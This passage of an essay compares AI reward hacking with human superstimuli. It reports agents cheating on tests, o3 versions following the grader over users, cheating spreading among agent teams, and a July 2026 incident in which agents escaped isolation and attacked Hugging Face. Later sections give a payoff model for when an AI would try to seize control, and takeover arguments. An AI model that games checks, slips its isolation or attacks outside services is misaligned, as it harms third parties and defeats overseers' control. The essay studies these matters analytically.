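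More capable models do not always cheat more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models in the first and Anthropic's Claude models in the second. A third comparison found the opposite. Task difficulty seems to have a more consistent effect, since some models that behave well on a standard task cheat on a harder version. More capable models tend to find more elaborate ways to cheat. Rogero's employer has long warned of disaster from AI, and his survey concentrates on failures, but he reports this conflicting evidence fairly.

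A high rate of cheating doesn't show what an agent is aiming at, because the agent might be trying to please the user and think the shortcut is acceptable. To investigate what models aim at, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained copies of a model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs about what the grader preferred. If the copies then behaved differently, their beliefs about the grader had caused the difference.

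Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 that had gone through reinforcement learning but no safety training. These models tended to favor what the grader rewarded over what users or developers wanted, and on some coding and alignment tasks the tendency grew as training continued. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model followed the grader instead of the user. The public does not use these versions, but the results suggest that reinforcement learning can train a model to pursue a score even when doing so conflicts with the request.

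### Cheating that spreads

Agents increasingly work in teams, where one can learn from another's cheating. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could report the fault, but it could pass every test only by breaking an explicit rule against cheating.

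Most of the results below come from gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
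| At least one cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents, with no marks on the work | 44% |

The model's training was the same in every row, so the differences came from the situation. When Vaid added one sentence telling single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Perhaps agents took acceptance as permission. They may also have copied cheats to pass tests they could not pass honestly, which would explain why many copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

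Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. In the networks, cheating reached 30% after three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and none of the problems could be passed honestly. The figures therefore show how agents respond to strong temptation, but are weak evidence of how often they cheat in ordinary work. As with the soldiers in Vietnam, a large share of otherwise well-behaved agents misbehaved when the setting was bad enough.

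### Wanting to know the score

A larger case happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined the agents' messages and their recorded reasoning, then published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

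Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the right answer to any task. But they spent days trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would also check how they had got their answers and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer, and stealing answer keys seems to have mattered less.

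The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. More than 90% of those already active on the message board joined in anyway, because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were inclined to help one another. Their deception mostly targeted the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

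Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to find out something useful for the rest. This doesn't fit the idea that each agent simply maximizes its own score, even though some of the volunteers thought they had nothing to lose because the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did.

Most of these agents pursued a limited goal, a passing mark that could not be improved on once they had it. They took extreme measures because they couldn't reach it by ordinary means. Similarly, a hungry person may steal bread without wanting to eat forever.

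### How often agents do the task as intended

AI agents that cheat get more attention than those that do their work. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, objects to this imbalance in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thinks people who worry about AI often treat bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that AI is hard to control, but don't treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier to control. He argues that they should count both.

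There have been many successes. When Vaid's agents worked alone, 93% followed the rule, even though that meant failing a test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. The research group Transluce examined records of people using coding agents in real work and found that the agents often lied about success and weakened checks, but it classed this behaviour as severe in nearly 2% of sessions.

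These figures leave out any cheating that investigators missed, and even a 2% rate adds up to a lot of harm if people run millions of sessions. Claude's perfect record also may not extend to other settings. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

Carlsmith's principle is sound, but how much each success counts depends on whether the agent had a tempting alternative. We learn little about an agent's values when it writes a correct program and cheating would have been harder, but much more when it reports a faulty test and accepts a failing mark. Likewise, a failure under extreme temptation counts for less than one in everyday work, so the July attack is weaker evidence about ordinary use than its scale suggests.

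He also wrote that AI systems had not yet gone rogue in pursuit of especially strange goals. The bad behaviour he knew of mostly served recognisable goals, such as finishing a task or being helpful, though he added that this could change fast. The July attack came later and was more serious than most earlier incidents, but its goal was to pass a test, which is not strange.

### Whether the cheating stops

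If agents aimed only to pass, they should stop cheating once they had passed, or at least return to the rules on the next task, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the networks of 256 agents, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem, even though cheating had spread widely on the first.

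Cheating during training can have longer-lasting effects, because training strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds. Anthropic found in 2025 that a model which learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Anthropic had more success telling the model during training that the hacks were allowed, so that using one no longer meant disobeying. Rogero notes that this method also has gaps.

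None of this shows an agent accumulating more score than it could use. The nearest case is an old experiment in which software learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the boat circled to collect them instead of finishing the race. More points were always available, so the software had no reward-based reason to stop. That was a simple program in a simulated game, and no deployed system described here has pursued a proxy without limit. GPT-4o flattered people too much but still answered their questions, and the July agents' goal was to pass.

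Yet the tests could hardly have shown unlimited pursuit, because a coding test usually has a top mark and the run ends soon after the agent submits its work. Until then, an agent seeking one pass may behave identically to an agent seeking as many passes as possible. The July agents also never found a general way to satisfy the scorer they imagined, so nobody could see what they would have done after finding one.

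### Enough reward, or ever more

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* bases a safety proposal on this difference. Suppose an AI wants a grader to give its work a high score. Nobody intended the AI to want this, but the developer can easily provide it. The developer could promise the AI a high score on every task unless the AI is caught undermining human control, plus a small bonus for good work. The paper compares this to how societies deal with hunger. Almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal to eat if they had to, so societies try to make sure people can get food honestly.

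A developer can find out how much reward is enough by offering the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward S and a gamble. The gamble has a 99% chance of giving the best reward the developer can easily provide and a 1% chance of giving a neutral outcome, such as an average score. The developer adjusts S until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two options. If the AI values that best reward at 1 and the neutral outcome at 0, S is then worth about 0.99.

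Suppose the AI could try to seize control of its own rewards, and that it would get the neutral outcome if it failed. It assigns probability c to the developer keeping the promise, so cooperating is worth 0.99c. Trying to seize control is worth q × V, where q is the chance of success and V is the value of what it would gain.

An AI that wants one high score gains nothing beyond that score, so V is 1. If c is 90%, it should cooperate unless it thinks its chance of escaping control is better than 89%. For an AI that always wants more, V could be enormous. If V is 1,000, a chance of about 1 in 1,100 would justify the attempt. The two AIs might write identical code for months, even though the second would try to escape at about a thousandth of the chance of success that the first would need.

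Redwood Research lists preferences that a developer could not satisfy with few resources, such as wanting to influence the version of the model that the company deploys, wanting things far away or in the distant future, and wanting reward as a means to long-term power. If an AI has a few such preferences among many modest ones, satisfying the modest ones could make matters worse by giving the ambitious ones more influence over what it does. A satisfied AI might also try less hard, which the bonus is meant to prevent.

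The hardest step is finding out what an AI wants. When the proposal's author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts it reluctantly accepted a $50 donation to a charity, with another $5 for completing the task, and in the other it refused to choose. Two attempts aren't enough to tell whether the denials were honest or whether the model expected people to disapprove of such preferences.

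A more informative experiment would give an agent full marks early, leave it running with further chances to raise its score, and see whether it took them. None of the studies described here did this. Højmark and colleagues show that some models follow the grader, but they don't show how much reward those models would need to get before they stopped seeking more.

A modest reward might have helped, at least with the July agents. Many had impossible tasks, and OpenAI could have promised a pass to any agent that correctly reported this. But an agent might then avoid a hard task by calling it impossible, so somebody would have to check the reports.

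## What the cases share and where they differ

The July agents did their own searching, whereas people who overeat or scroll for too long are mostly responding to something a company found for them. The human cases also differ in how far behaviour shifts, how many people go to an extreme, and whether users, on reflection, approve of what they do.

| Case | Who searches | Average shift in behaviour | Share at an extreme | What limits use | Do users endorse it on reflection? |
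|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-processed food | Food companies | 170 to 508 kcal a day more than on less processed food | 9.4% of US adults have a body mass index of 40 or more | Fullness, body weight, other goals | Often not: 11% of US adults take GLP-1 drugs to lose weight |
| Pornography | Websites and producers | Median use about once a month, with no sign that it has replaced partners on a large scale | 3.2% to 16.6% "at risk", depending on the questionnaire | Desire soon satisfied | Mixed: half of those above the strictest cut-off saw no serious problem |
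| Contraception | Couples, using methods that researchers developed | Births per woman down from about 5 in 1950 to 2.3, for several reasons | More than half of countries are below replacement level | Wish for children | Mostly, though 39% of people in 14 countries cited money as a limit on family size |
| Social media feeds | Ranking software and the companies that tune it | 16% to 31% of use is unwanted | About 5 to 10% of users in serious difficulty | Other activities, self-imposed time limits | Split: 42% wanted no change in phone use, about 40% wanted to cut it by over a fifth |
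| Drugs | Manufacturers and dealers | From 1.5% (heroin) to 92% (alcohol) of Americans had tried them | 9% (cannabis) to 32% (tobacco) of users had become dependent | Foresight, price, law, other rewards | Often not, among dependent users |

Ice cream has no row because the research on it concerns which foods people like, not how much more they eat.

In most rows the average shift is moderate, and a minority of people go much further. The minorities are hard to compare because the drug figures are shares of users, while the obesity figure is a share of all adults. Multiplying the share of Americans who had tried each drug by the share of those users who became dependent gives a figure for the whole population. In the early 1990s, about 24% of Americans aged 15 to 54 had been dependent on tobacco at some point, 14% on alcohol and 0.3% on heroin. Cigarettes were legal and sold everywhere. The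 number of people who become dependent on a product is therefore strongly affected by how easily they can get it, as well as by how strong it is.

Contraception doesn't fit the pattern. It defeats the original function of sexual desire more completely than crisps defeat the function of appetite, yet its users seem to regret it least. So how completely a product defeats a desire's original function doesn't show whether people wish they used it less.

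### Four shampoos or ten thousand experiments

Shoppers seriously consider only a few options. In *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990) collected figures for dozens of product types and found that people typically considered two to eight brands out of the 6 to 47 on sale. For shampoo, the median was four out of more than 30.

They explain this as a sensible response to effort. The best of five brands is usually a little better than the best of four, but looking at a fifth takes time and thought. If d is the cost of considering one more brand, it is worth adding when

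average value of the best of n + 1 − average value of the best of n > d

Suppose the brands' value to a shopper follows a bell curve, with value measured in standard deviations. The best of three brands is on average 0.85 above a typical brand, the best of four 1.03 and the best of five 1.16. If checking another brand is worth the effort only when it adds at least 0.15 (an invented figure), she stops at four, because a fifth would add only 0.13. If the threshold were 0.001, she would continue to roughly 300. So a shopper who settles for good enough may still want the best, and stop only because looking further takes too much effort.

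Companies can test variations much more easily. To develop its cherry vanilla flavour, the maker of Dr Pepper had people taste 61 formulas a total of 3,904 times, according to the Moss article on Grandmother Africa. Large web companies run thousands to tens of thousands of experiments a year to test different versions of their pages on users, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter from a book on the method.

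*Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than half of the ideas tested bring no meaningful improvement, and that in some fields 90% or more of experiments fail. A designer with a single idea would usually fail, but a company that tests 10,000 ideas with a 90% failure rate still finds 1,000 that work and can discard the others. Google's test of 41 shades of blue added $200 million to its annual revenue.

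This kind of search can miss small effects. To detect a change of δ in average spending, a company needs about 16σ²/δ² users in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of spending. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, visitors spend $1.25 on average and σ is $6. Detecting a 5% change takes about 147,000 users per group, but detecting a 0.02% change takes more than 9 billion, which is more than the world's population. Many companies also track "guardrail" measures that they try not to damage while raising their main score. But a slight harm to each user would be as hard to detect as a slight gain, even if the total harm across a billion people were large.

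Markets do reward products that people are happy with. Hauser (2011), in *A marketing science perspective on recognition-based heuristics*, argues that shoppers' simple rules mostly serve them well, partly because companies need customers to come back. He approximates a new product's market share as

share = awareness × availability × trial × repeat purchase

Advertising can persuade people to try a bad shampoo, but few will buy it twice. Repeat purchases are weaker evidence of satisfaction when a product is habit-forming, since many smokers keep buying cigarettes for years while trying to quit.

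### How a wider search picks worse prizes

A wide search can produce a bad choice even if nobody is trying to exploit the chooser. Alex Turner illustrates this with a raffle whose winner can pick any one prize. One prize is a book with a true value of 10, and the others are n widgets with a true value of 1 each. The winner rates every prize and takes the highest-rated one. His ratings are right on average but contain random errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget.

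The top-rated widget has an average rating of 1 + 4mₙ, where mₙ is the average of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation:

mₙ ≈ (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴

This is 1.54 for 10 widgets, 2.50 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The table also shows how often a widget beats the book and the average true worth of the winner's chosen prize.

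| Widgets | Average rating of top widget | Chance that he picks a widget | Average true value of his prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5% | 9.9 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 13% | 8.8 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 68% | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | Over 99% | 1.0 |

His poor judgement of widgets hardly matters when he is offered only one, but when he is offered 1,000 it almost always makes him miss out on the book, even though his judgement is no worse and the widgets are the same.

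This is a severe case of the optimizer's curse. The general result has a short proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Let R and V be the rating and true value of the option with the highest rating, and let R′ and V′ be those of the option that is truly best. Then R is at least R′, and V is at most V′, so

R − V ≥ R′ − V′

If ratings are correct on average, the right-hand side averages zero, so the chosen option's rating is on average too high or, at best, correct.

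The overrating shrinks when the options truly differ, but not quickly. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, consider three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the rating error apart. The chosen option is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.85 when all three are equally good. Their original 2006 paper had put the first figure at only 0.22. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for larger sets of options whose quality varies:

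average overrating = √(V(1 − λ)) mₙ

Here V is the variance of the rating errors, and λ is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences in quality. Even if λ is one half, the overrating is only 29% less than it would be if the options were all equally good.

Someone can overrate an option and still be right to choose it. If Turner's winner rated all the prizes with equal noise and knew nothing else about them, the top-rated one would still be his best bet, though he would probably like it less than he expected. He loses the book because he judges widgets much less accurately than books and ignores the difference.

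He could correct for it. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends combining each rating with one's earlier beliefs and giving noisier ratings less weight. Suppose he expects widgets to be worth about 1, with a standard deviation of 2. A widget's rating should then get a weight of 2²/(2² + 4²) = 0.2. A widget rated 14 falls to 1 + 0.2 × 13 = 3.6, and he takes the book. Ben-Haim reasonably asks where these earlier beliefs should come from. If the winner wrongly thought his errors had a standard deviation of 1, he would use a weight of 0.8, value the widget at 11.4 and probably still choose it.

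The raffle also assumes that the errors are independent. If he overrates all widgets together, perhaps because he is in the mood for gadgets, each extra widget adds less to the chance of a large error. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the top widget out of 1,000 would be rated 7.5 on average instead of 14.

A company can test far more widgets than a shopper would. Suppose it tests 1,000 on a panel and puts only the most appealing one on the shelf, next to the book. A shopper who compares just those two items would rate the widget at about 14, and she nearly always buys it. Considering few options no longer protects her, because the company has already searched through all 1,000 widgets.

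The panel's favourite has special appeal to shoppers only if they share the panel's errors. Arbuzov shows that averaging many judges' opinions removes individual judges' errors but keeps the ones they share. If ρ is the correlation between judges' biases, k judges remove bias only as well as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve judges do only as well as about 1.1 independent ones. Most tasters love sugar, so averaging thousands of tastings will cancel out one taster's bad mood but not the shared preference for sweetness.

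The company makes no mistake here, since it wants sales and the widget sells. Experimenters have ways to correct the inflated results of their winning tests, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. Such a correction would improve the company's sales forecast, but the shopper would still get a widget worth 1.

### What holds people back

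Most people stop well short of an extreme, partly because of their own desires. Satiety, for example, stopped people on the hospital ward even though the food was free. HuffPost also describes "sensory-specific satiety", in which one overwhelming flavour makes people feel full and want something different, perhaps because our ancestors needed varied nutrients. Food companies work around this limit by looking for flavours that are attractive without being overwhelming.

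Diminishing returns also come from a person's own values. Someone may love the first half-hour of videos in an evening and barely enjoy the fourth. This may be why people in the phone experiment gave up nearly an hour a day for only $2.50, since they could first cut the minutes they valued least.

Competing desires and foresight also restrain people from within. A student who turns down heroin for her family's sake acts on her own motive, although her knowledge of what the drug does usually comes from other people.

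Limited means and social rules are external restraints. Lack of money or time, laws, and disapproving neighbours can all restrain someone who would like to go further. But social rules are not always purely external, because people adopt many of them as their own. For example, a man who never drinks before six may have learned the rule from his father and forgotten where it came from.

Two of the cases show what happens when some outside limits disappear. On the ward, people ate about a fifth more of the engineered diet than of the plain one before they stopped. In Vietnam, around half of the soldiers who tried narcotics became dependent. Internal limits held fairly well for food, at least for two weeks, and much less well for heroin. The comparison is rough, since the soldiers were also at war and far from anything else they might have wanted to do.

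Companies can weaken both kinds of limit. Low prices let people buy more before they run out of money, dense food delays fullness, and endless scrolling removes the stopping point that a newspaper has. People's own values don't always limit them either, as some tyrants' pursuit of power shows.

### Are more capable people harder to capture?

If foresight protects people, those with more ability or education should smoke less and weigh less. On average they do, but they also tend to have richer parents and healthier friends. To get closer to cause and effect, researchers use *Mendelian randomization*, which compares people with different gene variants linked to a trait such as intelligence. They use these variants because chance largely decides which ones people inherit from their parents.

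Davies, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Multivariable two-sample Mendelian randomization estimates of the effects of intelligence and education*, applied Mendelian randomization to data from 138,670 British adults with an average age of 57. They estimated that raising intelligence by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average person and someone who outscores 84% of people, reduces the chance of being a current smoker by 3.5 percentage points, a large effect in a group where only 9% smoked. By their estimates, it also lowers body mass index by 0.9 and television viewing by half an hour a day, but raises alcohol consumption by 0.29 on a five-point scale.

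Much of the benefit seems to come through schooling. When Davies and colleagues separated the effects of intelligence and education, more education still reduced smoking, weight and television viewing, with viewing falling by 47 minutes a day per standard deviation of education. Intelligence had no clear effect on these three outcomes except through education. Higher intelligence and more education each still increased drinking.

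Sanderson, Davey Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Mendelian randomisation analysis of the effect of educational attainment and cognitive ability*, found much the same for smoking, using data from the same British project. For a given level of ability, each extra year of education made people about 4 percentage points less likely to smoke. For a given amount of education, people with higher ability were if anything more likely to have ever smoked, by an estimated 13 percentage points per standard deviation (uncertainty range 3 to 22), but a second analysis with other data found no clear effect. The researchers suggest that education may reduce smoking by making people more aware of the harm, making them more confident in their self-control, or surrounding them with non-smokers.

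The evidence on weight is less consistent. *An examination of multivariable Mendelian randomization* also found that education lowers body mass index, but its estimated effect of cognitive ability changed direction depending on the method. The review *What genome-wide association studies reveal* describes one study that found no effect of intelligence or education on body mass index, and a larger, later study that found intelligence lowers it.

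The random inheritance of genes doesn't remove every confounder. Educated parents pass on genes linked to education and also provide a different home. Davies and colleagues cite a study in which the variants that parents did not pass on still predicted their children's outcomes, about 30% as strongly as the inherited ones did. Estimates of the effect of people's own education may therefore include some of their parents' influence. Causation can also run the other way. *Does smoking cause lower educational attainment and general cognitive ability?* (Gage, Sallis and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether teenage smoking harms school results. The British participants were volunteers, healthier and better educated than average, and their intelligence test had only 13 questions. Their television habits are also a poor guide to how people use algorithmically ranked feeds.

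Education probably protects people from cigarettes and perhaps from overeating, but not from alcohol. Raw ability has little additional effect that these studies can detect. Sanderson and colleagues note that smoking has fallen much more in richer social groups than in poorer ones.

Capable people also work for the companies. Larsen and colleagues report that people in industry lead most of the advanced research on online experiments. An engineer may avoid cigarettes and limit her own screen time, but spend her working day finding ways to keep other people on an app. A more capable population could therefore have better defences but also face stronger temptations.

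### The examples that nobody lists

People who write about superstimuli choose candy, pornography and social media because those products succeeded. They rarely mention evolved responses that technology left more or less intact. Most people in rich countries can drink as much clean water as they like, but they stop when they are no longer thirsty. Central heating could make a living room uncomfortably hot, but people set the thermostat to a comfortable temperature. Fear of heights still keeps people away from cliff edges.

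Choosing examples in this way resembles the raffle. If a writer looks through dozens of human drives and picks the ones that seem to have gone most wrong, the typical drive will have gone less wrong than the examples suggest. Attempts to exploit a single drive are also selected this way. The products that took hold get more attention than Sora's falling downloads and the many failed experiments at web companies. Even the gull chicks ignored most of the striped rod's exaggerated features.

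Selection bias can also hide harm. Household surveys miss many of the worst-affected drug users, so they make moderate use look more typical than it is.

The way these cases were chosen makes it hard to say what share of human drives go wrong when technology improves, though it doesn't cast doubt on the individual cases. Tobacco is just as deadly however it came to be an example. A fairer count would start with a list of drives written before anyone checked what technology had done to each. Even then, people would disagree about how to classify them. For example, someone who thinks fizzy drinks exploit thirst, rather than a taste for sugar, would count thirst among the drives that went wrong instead of those that stayed intact.

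## What each side infers for AI with approximate values

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people have many desires like thirst, which technology can satisfy completely, and that an AI system probably would have such desires too, but they don't find this reassuring. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, they compare the need for oxygen with the wish for money. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but nobody stockpiles oxygen at home. Most people would take an easy way to become vastly richer. Someone with both desires always has a use for more resources, and so does an AI with a thousand modest wants and a single open-ended one.

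### One open-ended preference among many

A small model shows how this works. Suppose an agent has R units of resources. It spends x on a preference it can satisfy and y on a weak open-ended one, and its utility is

U = (1 − e^−x) + 0.01 ln(1 + y), with x + y = R

The first term rises quickly towards 1 and then hardly changes. The second starts out growing a hundred times more slowly but keeps growing. The agent does best when spending one more unit on either preference would bring the same benefit, which happens when e^−x = 0.01/(1 + y). With fewer than about 4.6 units, it spends everything on the first preference.

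| Resources (R) | Spent on the satiable preference | Spent on the open-ended preference | Open-ended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 38% |
| 100 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 18 | 999,982 | Over 99.99% |

Anyone who met this agent when it had four units would think it was easily satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares believe human restraint misleads us in the same way, because people can do so little with the effort they are willing to make. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they describe talking to people who say they have no great ambitions. They ask whether such a person could be talked into wiping out malaria if given a friendly genie that explained every side effect in advance.

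An AI may keep acting on a goal even after reaching its obvious end point. For example, an AI that only wanted to paint one car red could spend more energy checking that the car was red, then build defences in case anyone tried to paint it blue.

How the agent spends resources is a separate question from what it would risk to get them. Its utility is 1.014 with ten units and 1.138 with a million, so a hundred thousand times the resources makes it only 12% better off. If it could either keep its ten units or try to seize a million and be left with nothing if it failed, it should try only if its chance of success is above 89%. But if the open-ended term were 0.01y, so that every extra unit was worth as much as the last, a chance of about 1 in 9,600 would be enough.

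In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AI systems to be very risk averse, paying them for their work and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. These measures could help while an AI that tried to take over would still have a fair chance of failing. They would protect people much less from an AI that was almost certain to succeed, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

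They also doubt that developers could train an AI to hold back, because companies want agents that persist and reinforcement learning rewards persistence. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* cites OpenAI's o1 model, which found a way to read the answer in a hacking test that the testers hadn't planned for. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcing chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, which taught it to notice errors and try again. But like the July agents, o1 was pursuing a limited goal.

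Yudkowsky and Soares's view would look weaker if capable agents regularly left surplus money or computing power alone, even when they had far more than a job needed and saw no sign that anyone was watching. The two would probably not be persuaded, because they expect any restraint that developers train into an AI to be a "surface patch" that fails at higher levels of ability. Their view is therefore hard to test on AIs that are still weak enough to test safely.

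### Would people get a share?

The same model supports a hopeful reply. If the agent also cares slightly about people, and this concern is open-ended too, the model gains a third term, 0.001 ln(1 + z), where z is what the agent spends on them. An agent with a million units then spends about 91,000 of them, or 9%, on people. Once resources are plentiful, each open-ended preference of this form gets a share equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all such preferences. If people had a millionth of the weight and the agent controlled a galaxy of 100 billion stars, people would get about 100,000 stars.

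This result depends on the preferences having the same shape. If the agent's strange preference were worth 0.01y, people would get nothing however rich the agent became, because even the first unit spent on them would be worth less than another unit spent on the strange preference. If the strange preference were still worth 0.01y but the weight on people were 1 instead of 0.001, they would never get more than 99 units.

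Yudkowsky and Soares mainly dispute the idea that an AI that cared about people would care about them as they are. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that giving an AI some humanlike values isn't the same as giving it all human values at a low weight. An AI that cared a little about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, hold everyone to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people. Its other preferences would also interfere. Many people who love nature would still get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that liked people might similarly want to change people.

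The model also treats resources as interchangeable, but any AI would start out on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI content with a few solar systems would still begin by digging up this planet. It might also worry that people would build a rival. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, but Yudkowsky argues that an AI would still need a reason to leave Earth that sunlight, just as a man with $170 billion would need a reason to give someone $77.

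The comparison with the rich man is fair within limits, but an AI that learned from human writing may well have such a reason. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their list of distorted wishes is illustrative, not a forecast. More worrying evidence would be AI systems whose concern for people substitutes could satisfy, as sucralose satisfies a sweet tooth. GPT-4o's flattery was a mild example, since it pleased users without helping them.

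### Desires that get in each other's way

In the model, preferences compete only for resources. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* argues that people's desires also conflict more directly, and that these conflicts restrain them more than satiety does. A millionaire would accept a free $20 but won't sell sex on the street for it, because that would interfere with nearly everything else a millionaire wants. The reviewer could kill every mosquito in the back yard with pesticide and would feel no guilt about it, but doesn't because the spray would also kill the butterflies and fireflies.

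To add side effects like these to the model, suppose each unit spent on the open-ended preference does damage worth c to something else the agent values. The agent then stops spending on the preference when 0.01/(1 + y) = c. If c is 0.0001, it stops at 99 units, even with a million available.

But greater ability can weaken this restraint. If the agent finds a method that does a tenth of the damage, it uses 999 units instead of 99. The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence might invent a spray that killed only mosquitoes, but expects it to face other trade-offs. Those trade-offs would protect people only if harming people damaged something the AI valued. Many people are fond of chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that both chimpanzee species are endangered anyway, because people also want land and timber.

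The reviewer's account predicts that agents with many goals will stay hesitant and inconsistent as they become more capable. If they became more single-minded instead, that would be evidence against the account.

### Values that steer the search

Alex Turner thinks a value is a large collection of learned influences on decisions, rather than a utility function that an agent maximizes. Someone who likes candy grabs it on sight, plans a trip to get some when hungry, and salivates on hearing the word. If they lost the salivating habit, they would still like candy. They don't give every possible future a candy score, so a powerful search has no score to exploit. Liking candy influences which plans they think of, and they have no reason to look for a plan that would only fool them into believing they had candy.

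He contrasts two ways in which a mother might get her son to work at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or she could make him care about working hard. In the first case, a cleverer boy will find more ways to fool her, so her judgement has to withstand every plan he can think of. In the second, the boy has no interest in fooling anyone.

Turner also uses his own brother as an example. His brother presumably cares about him in an ordinary, imperfect way. Yet Turner believes that if his brother became a superintelligent dictator, the future would still contain a lot that Turner values, though it might be bad for other reasons. If so, slightly wrong values can survive an enormous increase in power. The evidence here is only a thought experiment. Turner raises the objection that evolution had a very long time to build people's care for relatives,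 and nothing similar has shaped AI. He replies that this explains where the care came from but not why it should be so robust.

Two other alignment researchers, Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah, think Turner has moved the problem without solving it. Byrnes imagines a programmer who wants an AI to value diamonds, but the AI learns a slightly different idea of what a diamond is. It then finds a way to make diamonds that it considers brilliant and the programmer considers a cheat. The AI's plan is consistent with its own values but still conflicts with what the programmer wanted.

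Shah asks why the mother should end up with a boy who values hard work. She might instead get one who values challenges, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, an AI that earned rewards for making pretty, transparent rocks might later fill the universe with quartz. Shah argues that if an agent's learned values direct its optimization, an agent with the wrong values will optimize hard for the wrong thing.

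By the end of the exchange, Shah and Turner disagreed less than it first appeared. Shah did not claim that an agent needs perfect values, and Turner thought its values should probably be fairly good. Losing one candy habit does little harm, but mistaking quartz for diamond could ruin everything, so it matters a lot which kind of mistake training tends to leave. The o3 versions that followed the grader instead of the user resemble the boy who cares about his mother's judgement, so training can evidently produce the kind of agent Turner warns against. Turner's account would be weaker if systems that started out caring about the real thing came to accept imitations as they grew more capable, and Shah's would be weaker if systems with modest errors kept producing good results as their options widened.

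### How small is a small difference?

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that people already live with differences in values. Even after long reflection, two people would probably want somewhat different things. If an AI's values fell within the human range, a future it controlled should be no worse on average than one controlled by some other person. Incentives make an even wider range of values safe, since most nasty people behave tolerably when it is in their interest.

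In Yudkowsky's original examples of fragility, the AI lacks a whole value. In one, it has every human value except a liking for novelty, so it repeats the same perfect day forever. Grace compares this to a child drawing a face from memory and forgetting the nose, a mistake that software trained on photographs almost never makes. She can't describe a small error that a well-trained system might plausibly have and that would be disastrous.

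Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who wrote a reply to Grace, agree that some small errors are harmless. Suppose people's true utility U and the AI's version U′ never differ by more than ε. Let s be the outcome the AI picks and s* the one that is best for people. Then

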